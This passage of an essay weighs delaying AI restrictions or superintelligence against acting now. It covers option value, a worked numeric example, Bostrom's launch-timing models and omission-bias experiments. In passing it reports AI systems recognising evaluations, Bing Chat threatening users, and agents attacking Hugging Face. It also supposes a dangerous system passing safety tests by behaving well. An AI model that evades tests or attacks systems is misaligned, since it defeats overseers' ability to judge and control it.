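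In this model, "waiting" means holding the technology where it is while time passes. The foundation's year of study is not waiting in this sense, because developers keep scaling up throughout it. Koh and Sanguanmoo want to preserve the option to halt later, and restraint in development today preserves it. Anyone who uses option value to defend postponing a restriction has to explain why the option to halt later matters less than the option not to restrict.

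Their own proposal is a speed limit, a cap on how far a developer may scale up in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. They prove that the right cap gives the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the developer privately knows and however little it cares about harm to others. A developer that chooses to go slower than the cap does so to keep its own options open, which also benefits the public. The cap is the only such policy that the regulator would never have a reason to abandon halfway. But the model has one developer and one regulator who can enforce the cap, so it doesn't cover a race between countries.

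Restrictions can also be hard to undo, because agencies and companies adapt to them and a country that falls behind may not catch up. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, suggests treating reversibility as a matter of degree, which depends on how much a decision's effects would fade on their own and how much someone could reverse them by trying. By that standard, a licensing rule that expires after a year is much easier to reverse than a treaty.

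### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented and only illustrate how the considerations fit together. A government is deciding whether to restrict the training of the most capable models. The restriction has a 60% chance of being good, with a gain of 100, and a 40% chance of being bad, with a loss of 80. Never restricting has a value of zero. The gain is net of any benefits of AI that the restriction would delay, a drawback that the philosopher Nick Bostrom has modelled separately. If the government waits a year, it loses 20% of the gain, because a late restriction prevents less harm. A bad restriction does the same damage whenever it starts.

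| Choice | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 80 | 28 |
| Wait, and the study settles the question | 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 0 | 48 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then act | 0.6 × 80 − 0.4 × 80 | 16 |

If a study is certain to settle the question, waiting is better by 20. Waiting lets the government avoid a bad restriction, an average gain of 0.4 × 80 = 32, while the delay causes an average loss of 0.6 × 20 = 12.

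Most studies aren't certain to settle anything. If the chance that a study settles the question is *s*, waiting is worth 48*s* + 16(1 − *s*), or 16 + 32*s*. This is more than 28 only if *s* is greater than 12/32, or 37.5%. Below that, the government should act now on the evidence it has.

If the study is sure to settle the question but the government loses a larger share *c* of the gain by waiting, then waiting is worth 60(1 − *c*). This stays above 28 until *c* reaches 1 − 28/60, or about 53%. If each year of waiting removes 20% of the remaining gain, waiting is justified for a three-year study, which is worth 60 × 0.8³ = 30.7, but not for a four-year one, which is worth 24.6.

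The government might also fail to act on a favourable answer, perhaps because an election intervenes or companies lobby against the bill. If it follows through with probability *f*, a perfect study is worth 48*f*, which is more than 28 only if *f* is above 28/48, or about 58%.

A plan to wait can pass each of these tests separately and still be worse than acting now. Suppose the study has a 70% chance of settling the question, and the government has a 70% chance of following through whenever it would be right to act. If the government were certain to follow through, waiting would be worth 16 + 32 × 0.7 = 38.4. Because it might not, waiting is worth only 38.4 × 0.7 = 26.9, and the government should act now.

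The comparison changes again if the government can undo a bad restriction. Suppose that after a year the restriction's effects show whether it was good, and that repealing a bad one limits the loss to 20. Acting now is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 20 = 52, which is more than the 48 from waiting for even a perfect study. The government learns from the restriction itself and gets the benefit of it in the meantime. Acting remains better as long as the loss from a bad restriction is less than 30, because at 30 it is worth 60 − 0.4 × 30 = 48. But the government has to be willing to repeal the restriction, which may be as difficult as passing it.

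The case for waiting also depends on how sure the government already is. If it were 90% sure that the restriction was good, a perfect study would prevent an average loss of 0.1 × 80 = 8, but the year's delay would forgo an average gain of 0.9 × 20 = 18. With these gains and losses, no study justifies a year's delay once the government is more than 80% sure.

The 20% is the weakest part of the example, because nobody knows how much of a restriction's value a year's delay would destroy. The loss could be much higher if AI capabilities grow tenfold in that time, as METR's recent trend suggests for some kinds of task.

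### What a decision to wait has to show

Someone who proposes to wait should be able to name a finding that would change the choice. If a foundation would fund a campaign whatever a poll of voters showed, the poll gives it no reason to delay. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* argues that delay can be better only if people expect to know more later or expect the action to become more beneficial. In the second case, the foundation might, for example, hold its money until a new legislature takes office, even if it didn't need to learn anything in the meantime.

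The wait also needs an end date, when the staff will decide with whatever evidence they have. Otherwise each disappointing study becomes a reason to run another, and the harm from delay keeps growing.

There should be a limit to what is lost by waiting. The staff should estimate what the campaign will lose, and what might happen during the year that no later grant could put right. If the danger is a catastrophe, they have to show either that it is unlikely to happen within the year or that an earlier grant wouldn't have made much difference to it.

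Finally, they must be ready to act on the answer. A foundation can set the money aside, and a government can draft the bill and schedule the vote. The foundation in the opening example meets these standards fairly well, since it has the money and has promised an answer by January. But it hasn't said what finding would make it refuse, and the campaign may not last the year.

Writers on business strategy have set similar conditions. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) cites Adner and Levinthal's warning that not every series of decisions is a real option, an investment opportunity that works like a financial option. To have a real option, a firm needs a credible right to act later, a limit on its losses, and a meaningful decision to make then. A meaningful decision requires a finding that could change the choice. A credible right is close to readiness, but it also depends on other people,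 since a legislature that waits may lose its majority.

AI policy differs most from business in the limit on losses from waiting. In Tewari's model, a firm considering whether to adopt AI pays nothing while it waits. If the technology disappoints, the firm doesn't buy it, so waiting can never be worth less than zero. Citizens live with the risks from AI whether or not their government has decided what to do about them, so the government can't assume, as a firm often can, that the losses from waiting are limited.

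Tewari, who works for a venture capital firm, also distinguishes passive waiting from running a pilot. A firm that runs a pilot spends a limited amount to learn how to use the technology and can still abandon it. The pilot is better than waiting exactly when what the firm learns is worth more than the pilot costs. The foundation could do something similar by giving the campaign a tenth of the money to test its message in one state. This would teach the staff things that a desk study couldn't and keep the campaign going in the meantime.

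### The case for strategy research

Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson make the most developed case for putting research before action. They wrote it for Convergence, an organisation founded to do strategy research on existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or long-term future. They place strategy research between the study of what to value and the study of tactics. Strategy includes questions such as how to divide money among existential risks, while tactics includes questions such as how to build trust between the American and Chinese governments over AI.

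The main argument for this view is that people who want to reduce existential risks don't yet know which actions help, which make no difference and which do harm. Its proponents quote Bostrom, who wrote in *Superintelligence* that for many key factors we don't even know whether the effect is good or bad. Acting without this knowledge can backfire. If campaigners approach the wrong policymakers, or approach the right ones badly, governments may take the danger less seriously. Proponents argue that research is less likely to do direct harm, because its advice is general and there is time to correct mistakes before anyone acts on it. Research has also helped before, as when researchers realised that AI and synthetic biology might be existential risks.

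Rozendal and colleagues don't think research should always come first. They expect progress to be slow while a field is new, then fast, and then slow again once researchers have answered the big questions or found that they can't. At that point, extra effort should go to tactics and action. On this basis, they answer the complaint that their community thinks too much and does too little by saying that it is still focusing on research and will act more as it gains clarity.

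That reply doesn't include a date or a finding that would end the research phase, so it can't by itself justify any particular wait. But the essay describes three circumstances that would weaken the case for research. One is that a dangerous event, such as the arrival of human-level AI, may come before the research has had time to produce useful results. The essay expresses reluctance to assume this, because hurried action can do lasting damage and many promising strategies take a long time. The AI Futures Project's forecasts now make the assumption harder to reject.

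The second is that people may already know enough and lack only the willingness or power to act, in which case lobbying would do more good than further study. The third is that someone else may be about to do something hard to reverse, such as adopting a premature national AI policy, and others may have to respond before they feel ready.

The research may also find little. One commenter on the essay thought there were many more important considerations to discover, but doubted that this kind of research could reliably find them, and invited proof to the contrary in the form of valuable results within a few years. In the worked example, the disagreement is about whether the study has more or less than a 37.5% chance of settling the question.

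Strategists can learn some of what they need to know only by acting. Rozendal and colleagues accept that it is hard to tell how receptive policymakers are without talking to them, and they recommend putting some resources into tactics and action even now. The foundation could talk to policymakers as part of its year of study, which would carry much less risk than a national campaign.

Another reason to delay is that better AI may do the research faster, as Dickens's commenter calebp expected for some philosophical problems. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models the related choice of when to schedule a fixed-length period of safety research during AI development. If research is equally productive at every stage and its results stay useful, the best time is the beginning, because the results then protect every later model. Postponing the research is worthwhile only if stronger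 models make it more productive and early results would have gone out of date. Even then, the earlier models run without its protection, and the research period itself may be more dangerous with stronger models.

### The evidence dilemma

Governments face a version of this problem that more study can't solve, because AI changes as they study it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call it the "evidence dilemma" in the second *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 100 experts helped to produce. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench ineffective or even harmful rules, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm.

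The *International AI Safety Report* makes no policy recommendations, but it gives reasons to think that governments may learn less from waiting than they expect. Tests before a model's release don't reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be, and models have become more likely to detect that they are being tested. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep important information private.

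Evidence also goes out of date. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control and leave people no clear way to regain it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face five months later. The attack ended, so it doesn't contradict that assessment. But a government that had based a two-year plan on the assessment would have had good reason to reconsider the plan by August.

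### Rules that produce evidence

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers argued that policymakers should require strong evidence of risk before adopting "highly committal" rules on AI. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, went further and wanted governments to keep to existing regulation until they understood AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds to what computers could already do. Both positions reflect a sensible concern. Officials who don't understand a danger may regulate the wrong thing and burden companies and the public with rules that protect nobody.

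Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that demanding too much evidence before acting can make evidence harder to get. Companies choose what to reveal. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms, such as subtle bias, are also harder to measure. Unprecedented disasters leave no record until they happen. The space shuttle *Challenger* completed nine flights before it was destroyed in 1986, and engineers who looked only at those flights would have thought it safe.

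Casper and colleagues then distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, though not always a decisive one. But they think ignorance strengthens the case for process rules, because the less a government knows, the more it needs rules that make developers collect and share information.

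They list 15 aims for such regulation. Governments could require developers to:

- register their most capable systems, whether or not they plan to release them
- pay for independent risk assessments and report the results
- document how they would shut a system down
- report serious incidents promptly

Governments could also protect whistleblowers and let courts compare a company's safety documents with those of its competitors. According to a February 2025 count by Casper and colleagues, the European Union had adopted 14 of the 15 aims at least in part, while the United Kingdom and the United States had each adopted one, which was to set up a national AI institute.

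In the worked example, such rules could matter even to a government that wants to wait. Suppose a study has only a 30% chance of settling whether a restriction would be good. Waiting is then worth 16 + 32 × 0.3 = 25.6, less than acting now, so the government should act. If process rules raised the chance to 50%, waiting would be worth 32, and the government would be right to postpone the restriction. People who sincerely want more evidence before restricting AI therefore have a strong reason to support rules that produce it.

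One objection is that 15 sets of requirements would burden developers. Casper and colleagues reply that documentation requirements are much less burdensome than bans, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already publicly committed to the most demanding measures, including risk assessments. They make the same argument for rules that apply only above a certain amount of spending or computing power. Both are poor measures of danger, which matters a great deal if the rule is a ban, but a duty to register would at worst make some harmless companies register unnecessarily.

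Another objection is that process rules will lead to substantive ones. The reply is that this would happen only if the information from process rules persuaded policymakers that stronger rules were necessary, and a democracy shouldn't protect itself from information about its own risks. This reply is convincing as long as policymakers interpret the information well, though a company might reasonably fear that a frightening but misleading test result would lead to a bad law.

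Another argument for making documentation compulsory is that a company that investigates its own risks can otherwise end up worse off than one that avoids finding out. Lawyers often advise companies not to write down that a product may be dangerous, because the other side could use the document in court. If every developer has to keep such records and show them to outsiders, a company no longer benefits from avoiding the knowledge.

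This case for process rules leaves out their limits. An assessment may give false reassurance if the model recognises it as a test, and a falsely reassured government may wait longer than one that knows it is ignorant. A report also doesn't stop anything by itself. If officials receive alarming results and do nothing, the rules have informed them without making them readier to act.

The two sides have moved closer together. By 2025 all seventeen original researchers and three others were urging governments to encourage testing before release, require more disclosure, monitor harms after release and protect outside researchers from legal threats. They also recommended "if-then" plans, which set out in advance how a government will respond to particular evidence. With such a plan, people who disagree about whether the evidence will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does. The plan also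 deals with the problem of follow-through, provided the government keeps to it.

They still disagree about how much proof a ban or a strict limit requires, and how anyone will know when there is enough. The 2024 proposal ended with four milestones, including a list of the ways in which AI could cause harm and research on the marginal risk of each. Casper and colleagues complain that the milestones were so vague that existing work arguably already met them. A government that postponed regulation until it reached such milestones could wait indefinitely, or claim at any time that it had waited long enough.

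Casper and colleagues also suspect that some calls for evidence are meant to delay regulation. They ask readers to guess the sources of three similar statements: a doctor's 1965 testimony that Congress should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and a 2024 letter by members of Congress opposing a Californian AI bill. S. J. Green, who helped British American Tobacco delay regulation as its head of research, later said that a demand for scientific proof "is always a formula for inaction and delay". Casper and colleagues add that five of the seventeen researchers behind the 2024 proposal had ties to companies, including Meta and Databricks, and that the proposal didn't list these ties. When the group wrote again in 2025, it disclosed such ties and acknowledged that the tobacco industry had exploited scientific uncertainty.

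The tobacco parallel shows that people can misuse the argument for waiting, but a bad motive doesn't make an argument wrong. Tobacco companies cast doubt on harms that researchers had already documented, whereas the most serious dangers from AI mostly lie in the future, and experts honestly disagree about them. People's response to rules that would produce evidence is a better guide to whether their calls for it are sincere. If a company asks governments to wait for proof but opposes independent tests of its models, governments can learn very little by waiting.

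## The view that delaying AI is the harmful omission

If the foundation's staff are responsible for what happens while they put off a decision, then campaigners for a pause are also responsible for the effects of delaying AI. People die every day of diseases that more capable AI might cure. On this view, a successful campaign harms those people by leaving them to die.

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that any slowing of AI will cause deaths. He called it "a form of murder" when people die because others stopped the creation of an AI that would have saved them.

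Murder usually requires an intention to kill, and campaigners for a pause don't intend anyone to die of cancer. Calling a pause murder also requires the strong claim that letting people die is as bad as killing them. Applied consistently, that claim means a company would be a murderer too if someone died because it left out a safeguard. The charge covers only deaths that a pause would cause. Doctors could keep using existing models during a halt to the training of stronger ones, so the halt would cause only the deaths that just the stronger models could have prevented.

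None of this refutes the weaker claim that delay has victims and needs a defence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has tried to work out how much delay can be justified.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery for severe heart disease. The patient may die on the operating table, but will probably die within months without the operation. Bostrom rejects several writers' comparison to Russian roulette, because a person who declines to play roulette walks away healthy. He replies to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that everyone also dies if nobody builds it. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and everyone now alive will eventually die too unless something changes.

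He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

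(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

This result depends mostly on the 1,400-year life expectancy. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if the later years were also twice as good. The calculation also assumes that everyone gets the treatment. If only one person in a hundred got it and the rest lived as they do now, average life expectancy after a safe launch would be about 54 years, and the limit would fall to 25%. The calculation also leaves out outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls the AI, which one reader raised in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

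### How long to wait

The launch could also come later, so Bostrom next asks when it should happen. In his timing model, people die at a rate of 2.5% a year until the launch. Each year, safety research cuts *P*, the risk that the launch would kill everyone, by a fixed percentage *g*, so the risk shrinks continuously at the rate *r* = −ln(1 − *g*).

The best moment to launch is when a little more waiting would gain as much as it loses. Measured in years of life per year of waiting, there are three effects:

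- The risk falls by *rP*, and each unit of risk removed is worth 1,400 years, so waiting gains 1,400*rP*.
- People live through the wait, which gains 1.
- Some people die before the launch and lose their chance of a long life, which costs 0.025 × 1,400 × (1 − *P*), or 35(1 − *P*).

Waiting stops being worthwhile when 1,400*rP* + 1 = 35(1 − *P*), which gives

*P* = 34 / (35 + 1,400*r*).

If the risk is 50% today and falls by 10% a year, then *r* is 0.105, and by the formula the best time to launch is when the risk reaches 18.6%. The risk takes ln(0.5/0.186)/0.105, or about 9.4 years, to fall that far. The formula in Bostrom's appendix and his table of optimal delays give the same answer. About 21% of the people now alive would die during the wait, but average life expectancy would be about 910 years, compared with 700 for an immediate launch.

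| Yearly fall in risk | Risk at which to launch | Wait if the risk is now 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None |
| 1% | 69% | None |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years |

The longest waits are justified when safety research moves at a moderate pace. When it is fast, the danger is soon gone, and when it is very slow, people die waiting while AI gets barely any safer. Disturbingly, the slow case implies that the worse people are at making AI safe, the more dangerous an AI they should launch, up to the simple model's limit of 97% risk.

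A reader who recoded the model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* found one misprint in its table of delays. For a starting risk of 95% that falls by 1% a year, the table lists 14.3 years, but the formula gives 31.4.

Bostrom then adds features that people's real preferences might have. A discount rate of 3% a year makes distant years count for less, which favours waiting. A better quality of life after the launch favours hurrying. He also makes extra years count for less as a life gets longer, which again favours waiting, because few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately.

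He concludes that such changes don't alter the basic result, which is true when safety research is quick. If the starting risk is 50% and halves every year, the best wait stays between 3.2 and 3.9 years under all of the changes. But if the same risk falls by only 1% a year, the best wait varies widely. In the basic model it is zero, meaning an immediate launch. Discounting raises it to 29 years, doubling the quality of later life returns it to zero, and the declining value of extra years raises it to 4.4 years. People who want a long pause mostly fear that safety research is slow and the risk is high, and the model gives little guidance in that case.

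### A pause at the end

The version of the model that most resembles a policy splits the time before launch into two phases. The first lasts until someone has a system ready to deploy, and the second is a deliberate pause before anyone deploys it widely. Bostrom expects safety research to speed up sharply at the start of the second phase, because researchers can then study the real system and use it in their work. In his main scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years and 25% a year for the next full year, for a total reduction of 48%. After that it falls by only 5% or 10% a year for five years, and then by 2% a year.

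Those numbers lead almost directly to short pauses. If a system were ready today and later progress ran at 5% a year, the best pause would be 3.6 months for a starting risk of 5%, 1.3 years for a risk of 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years for a risk of 80% or more.

If people could also speed up the first phase, they often should. Suppose the system is five years away and launching one today would carry a 20% risk. The best plan is then to build it immediately and pause for 1.3 years, which brings the launch forward by 3.7 years. At a starting risk of 80%, though, the best plan is to take the full five years and then pause for another two or three. Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He supports pausing, but much later than the campaign in the opening example does.

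All this depends on the burst of safety progress, whose size Bostrom assumed. Researchers surely learn more from a real system than from a guess about one. But in his model, the system can destroy humanity only when someone launches it. If a system can do damage during testing, as OpenAI's agents did, studying it is also risky, and rushing to build it looks less attractive. Bostrom considers a world in which ordinary death rates double once such systems exist. For a starting risk of 20%, the best pause then shrinks from 1.3 years to 6.6 months, so danger during the pause becomes a reason to end it sooner. If the danger comes from the system itself, it is also a reason to delay building it.

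He also considers a case where nobody knows the risk but researchers can test for it. The true starting risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. Researchers run a new test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. The best plan is then to let the test results determine when to launch, instead of fixing a date in advance. In one scenario where the system is ready now, the average wait is 1.4 years if the system started at 1% risk and 8.9 years if it started at 99%. Compared with the best fixed date, testing in this scenario lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.05 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. When later progress is faster, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years but raises the risk slightly.

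Like other plans to wait for evidence, this one works only if the people in charge act on the results and the system doesn't recognise the tests. A dangerous system that recognised them could pass by behaving well, and each pass would bring the launch nearer.

### People who do not exist yet

So far the model counts only people who are alive now. Bostrom's well-known earlier paper, *Astronomical Waste* (2003), instead considered how many people could live if humanity spread to other stars. Even on a conservative estimate, every second of delay loses the potential for more than ten trillion lives, which seems to be a very powerful argument for haste.

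He drew the opposite conclusion. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny part of the future, while extinction loses all of it. A 1% chance of losing a billion years is an expected loss of ten million years. Someone who wants as many good lives as possible should therefore accept a delay of over 10 million years to cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point.

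The two papers are consistent. Bostrom noted in 2003 that someone concerned with people who exist regardless of our choices should care more about speed, since those people must survive to enjoy the benefits. The 2026 paper works out that case. Together, they show that how much speed matters depends mostly on whose interests count.

In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) took the survival of humanity as the goal. The risk of waiting is then the chance that something else destroys humanity, which is far smaller than 2.5% a year. If these other dangers add up to 0.1% a year (an invented figure), and the risk from launching AGI starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait grows from 9.4 years to about 38, when the launch risk is just under 1%. Binder was surprised to find that risks of a few percent could still be a rational gamble for humanity. He also warned that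 selfish actors would rationally accept more risk than that, so giving them better safety techniques might not make everyone safer.

Most people fall somewhere in between, caring both about those now alive and about what comes after. The reader who found the misprint tested how much a little concern for the future would change the wait. Suppose people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the wait grows from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy would fall from about 1,120 years to about 1,008, and the risk at launch from about 19% to about 6%. Every delay in the table grew by at least four years.

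In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said he would not defend counting only existing people as the correct view overall. He thought it might be part of a more plausible view and was worth examining separately. Examining it separately is reasonable as philosophy, but it means his delays can serve as advice on when to launch only for people who share the assumption.

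### Whose operation is it?

Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom says nothing about consent, whereas a heart patient decides whether to have the operation. Häggström would require consent from a solid majority of the world's population. He also doubts that people want what the model maximises. He thinks most people would find it absurd to be asked what risk of being killed in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000. Imposing the gamble on them anyway, on the ground that it serves their real interests, would be a kind of paternalism that he rejects.

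Bostrom answered a similar complaint online by saying that a patient who makes the final decision can still want someone to set out the trade-offs. An analysis of people's interests need not settle who should choose. This defends the calculation, but the comparison with surgery also makes launching AI sound permissible, and surgery is permissible largely because the patient consents.

Consent matters more here because people's interests differ. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should generally want an earlier launch. He adds that a policy of giving priority to the worst off would therefore favour an earlier launch. By his formula, if the risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, someone with ten years left would do best to wait about four months and launch at a risk of 48%, while someone with sixty years left would do best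 to wait nearly 13 years, until the risk was 13%.

These two people can't each have the operation when it suits them, since one launch decides for both. An early launch would expose the younger person to far more danger than is in their interest, and a late one would probably come after the older person's death. Bostrom suggests that love for grandchildren, which is a reason to delay, roughly cancels out love for parents and grandparents, which is a reason to launch sooner. Even if the two balance on average, the conflict between strangers remains.

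### Deaths from ageing and deaths from AI

The model treats a year of life lost to ageing and a year lost to AI as equally bad. Someone who holds the doctrine of doing and allowing would object that killing people is worse than failing to save them. On this view, a developer that launches a system that kills everyone does something worse than a developer that holds back and so fails to save people who are dying of ageing.

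The simple model could include this by giving extra weight to the years that a launch destroys. In that model, a launch gives each person 1,360 years with probability 1 − *x* and takes away 40 with probability *x*. If the lost years count ten times as much, launching is worthwhile when 1,360(1 − *x*) > 400*x*. Because the promised gain is so large, this tenfold penalty for killing lowers the highest acceptable *x* only from 97% to 77%.

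Most defenders of the doctrine wouldn't reason this way, however. They don't think the rescue worker may push the boulder onto Charlie if the men in the car have enough years ahead of them. The duty not to kill limits how people may pursue good results, and a bigger benefit does not automatically override it, though many of them would allow exceptions to prevent a disaster.

A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* cited a footnote in which Bostrom allows the risk of doom to stand for the share of people who die. Under the paper's simple model, killing 97% of humanity for certain to give the other 3% very long lives would then count as an improvement, because average remaining life expectancy would rise slightly, from 40 years to 0.03 × 1,400 = 42. Almost everyone would find this monstrous. Yet the commenter argued that it is better than a 97% chance of killing everybody, because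 the survivors could at least carry on the human race.

Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when life expectancy goes up, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. His later models reduce the appeal of such gambles, though they still allow launches at high risk when safety progress is slow. He also said there may be reasons to see killing a random part of the population differently from "allowing technological progress to continue".

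That last reply relies on a moral difference between killing and letting events continue, but that difference must be small for the argument against delay to work. If the difference matters, then killing people with AI is also morally different from letting them die of old age. The reply may help defend a government that merely leaves developers alone, but not a developer, which would be launching the system itself.

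Bostrom's better answer to the comparison with Charlie is that Charlie gains nothing from the boulder that kills him, whereas everyone exposed to a launch also stands to gain from it, and each person's life expectancy may rise. But Kamm's ruthless ambulance also improves every resident's chances, and buying it still seems wrong. Those who accept the doctrine are therefore likely to think that a launch, like surgery, requires people's consent as well as a benefit on average.

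The doctrine can also count against a pause. In the same discussion, one commenter argued that a government forcibly stopping companies from developing a cure is like a man holding a gun to a surgeon's head while the patient dies. Another replied that delayed medicine is a benefit forgone, and that people can sue a factory whose fumes gave them cancer but not a scientist who retires when another year of work would have produced a cure.

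Each position is right about a different decision-maker. A developer that chooses to slow down is like the scientist, and at most it allows deaths it might have prevented. A government that orders a halt blocks other people's efforts. If those efforts would have saved lives, McMahan's conditions suggest that the government does harm rather than merely allowing it, because it removes a protection it did not provide. The foundation that pays for the campaign would have helped cause that harm.

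Even so, the comparison with the surgeon leaves out the reason for the halt. Suppose the operation might also kill everyone else in the hospital, none of whom had agreed to it. Stopping the surgeon would then protect them, and could be justified even if the patient died. The government would still owe an explanation to people who might have lived, and would have to show that the danger was serious and that a less drastic measure would not be enough.

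### From the model to a policy

Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. It leaves out future generations and what he calls arcane considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds. It also assumes that someone can choose the launch date, when in fact nobody controls it and attempts to change it have other effects. Häggström suspects that these caveats let Bostrom disown a conclusion that readers will draw from the paper anyway.

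The date might also change if medicine improved without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that an effective treatment for ageing would make a much longer wait worthwhile, and that narrower AI might help to find one. One commenter complained that he never estimates how likely this is, although few other facts would matter as much. A government could fund research on ageing while it restrained frontier AI, which would reduce the deaths a pause could cause.

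Bostrom also lists ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire:

- It comes too early and seems pointless, so people refuse to pause later when it would help.
- Development moves to less careful countries, secret programmes or the military.
- Hardware and algorithms keep improving, so progress is sudden and more dangerous when the pause ends.
- Enforcing it requires a powerful system of control, which pushes politics in a totalitarian direction.
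- A short pause becomes permanent, because each time the launch date arrives people decide to wait a little longer.

Another commenter answered that several of these describe a failed pause, and that a proper one would also cover hardware and algorithms. But campaigners may not get the pause they ask for, so the foundation's staff would have to weigh the chance of a bungled pause against the chance of a good one. A pause could also delay AI permanently, just as a study without an end date could permanently delay a safety decision. Requiring a fresh vote to continue the pause would reduce that danger.

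Bostrom is most comfortable with a pause in which a leading developer uses up its own lead to take extra precautions, since this needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. He also sees some promise in a short agreement between the United States and China to suspend large training runs, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres are idle. But he puts the current lead of any developer at a few months, and the best pause in his model is often longer than a year. A developer acting alone could not pause for that long and stay ahead, so even the late pause he prefers would probably need the kind of agreement or government order that he worries about.

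## What experiments show about the preference for omission

Every argument so far is based on the assumption that the foundation's staff would weigh a year of study against a grant and choose the better one. But they might favour waiting simply because harm from doing nothing feels less like their fault. Psychologists call this omission bias. The term covers both judging a harm more leniently when someone allowed it than when someone caused it, and choosing not to act even when that does more harm. These two tendencies need separate evidence.

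### Vaccines, salad dressing and trains

The psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron studied choices of this kind in *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (1990). They asked people to imagine that a flu epidemic would kill 10 in every 10,000 children. A vaccine would prevent the flu but would kill some children. Participants named the highest death rate from the vaccine at which they would still vaccinate their own child. Someone who only wanted the child to live should have accepted any rate below 10. Baron and Ritov reported in *Reference points and omission bias* (1994) that most people gave a figure well below 9. Their average was about 5, and some would accept no risk from the vaccine.

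A parent who would accept at most 5 deaths per 10,000 from a vaccine would refuse one that kills 7 in 10,000. If the parents of a million children refused it, 1,000 children would die instead of 700.

The reluctance fell sharply when the experimenters said that the vaccine would kill only children whom the flu would have killed anyway. It grew when they said that some children belonged to a high-risk group, even though the overall risk was the same and no test could identify those children. Information that nobody can get should not affect the decision, but people became less willing to act when they knew it was missing. Much of what the foundation's staff would like to know about a pause may also be impossible to find out.

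In *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) studied how people judge others' acts and omissions. In one story, John will play the tennis star Ivan Lendl in a final the next day. John knows that the house salad dressing contains cayenne pepper, which would make Lendl ill. In one ending, John recommends the dressing. In another, Lendl orders it unprompted and John says nothing. Of 57 students, 37 rated the silence less immoral than the recommendation, and one rated it worse. In a second story, a witness to a car accident either lies to the police or keeps quiet, and 39 of the 57 rated keeping quiet less bad.

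People might reasonably think that a man who recommends the dressing is more determined to do harm than one who keeps quiet. Spranca and colleagues therefore changed the story so that John was about to recommend the dressing when Lendl ordered it himself. Of the 33 people who agreed that John's intention was the same either way, 10 still thought recommending the dressing was worse than keeping quiet, and none thought the reverse. This was a much smaller share than before, but the experimenters had also changed other details, so intention may not account for the whole drop.

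Another experiment came closer to a policy decision. In one version, an infection had a 20% chance of causing brain damage, and the treatment that would prevent this had a 15% chance of causing brain damage itself. Other versions swapped the two figures. Forty-eight people rated each option from −100 to 100, imagining themselves as a doctor, a patient and a public health official. On average, they rated doing nothing 16 points higher than treating, across a set of cases in which the two options were equally risky overall. The gap was 23 points for the official, 14 for the patient and 11 for the doctor, although these differences could have been due to chance.

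Even so, most people preferred the safer option. When treatment was safer, it got an average rating of about 49, against −37 for doing nothing. People preferred the more dangerous option in 13% of comparisons when that option was doing nothing and in 2% when it was treatment. If the foundation's staff resemble these participants, omission bias would tip a close decision towards waiting but would seldom outweigh a clear case for acting.

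Spranca and colleagues also studied what makes an omission seem less bad. In their example, a soldier wants to miss a radio message ordering him on a difficult mission. In one version, the antenna already points the wrong way and he leaves it. In another, he is standing in front of the antenna, blocking the signal, and he doesn't move. He does nothing in either case, but 14 of 27 people thought it worse to stand in the way. It seemed to matter that, in the first version, the message would have failed to arrive even without him. Bennett rejected this same excuse, that a harm would have happened without the person.

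### Criticism and replication

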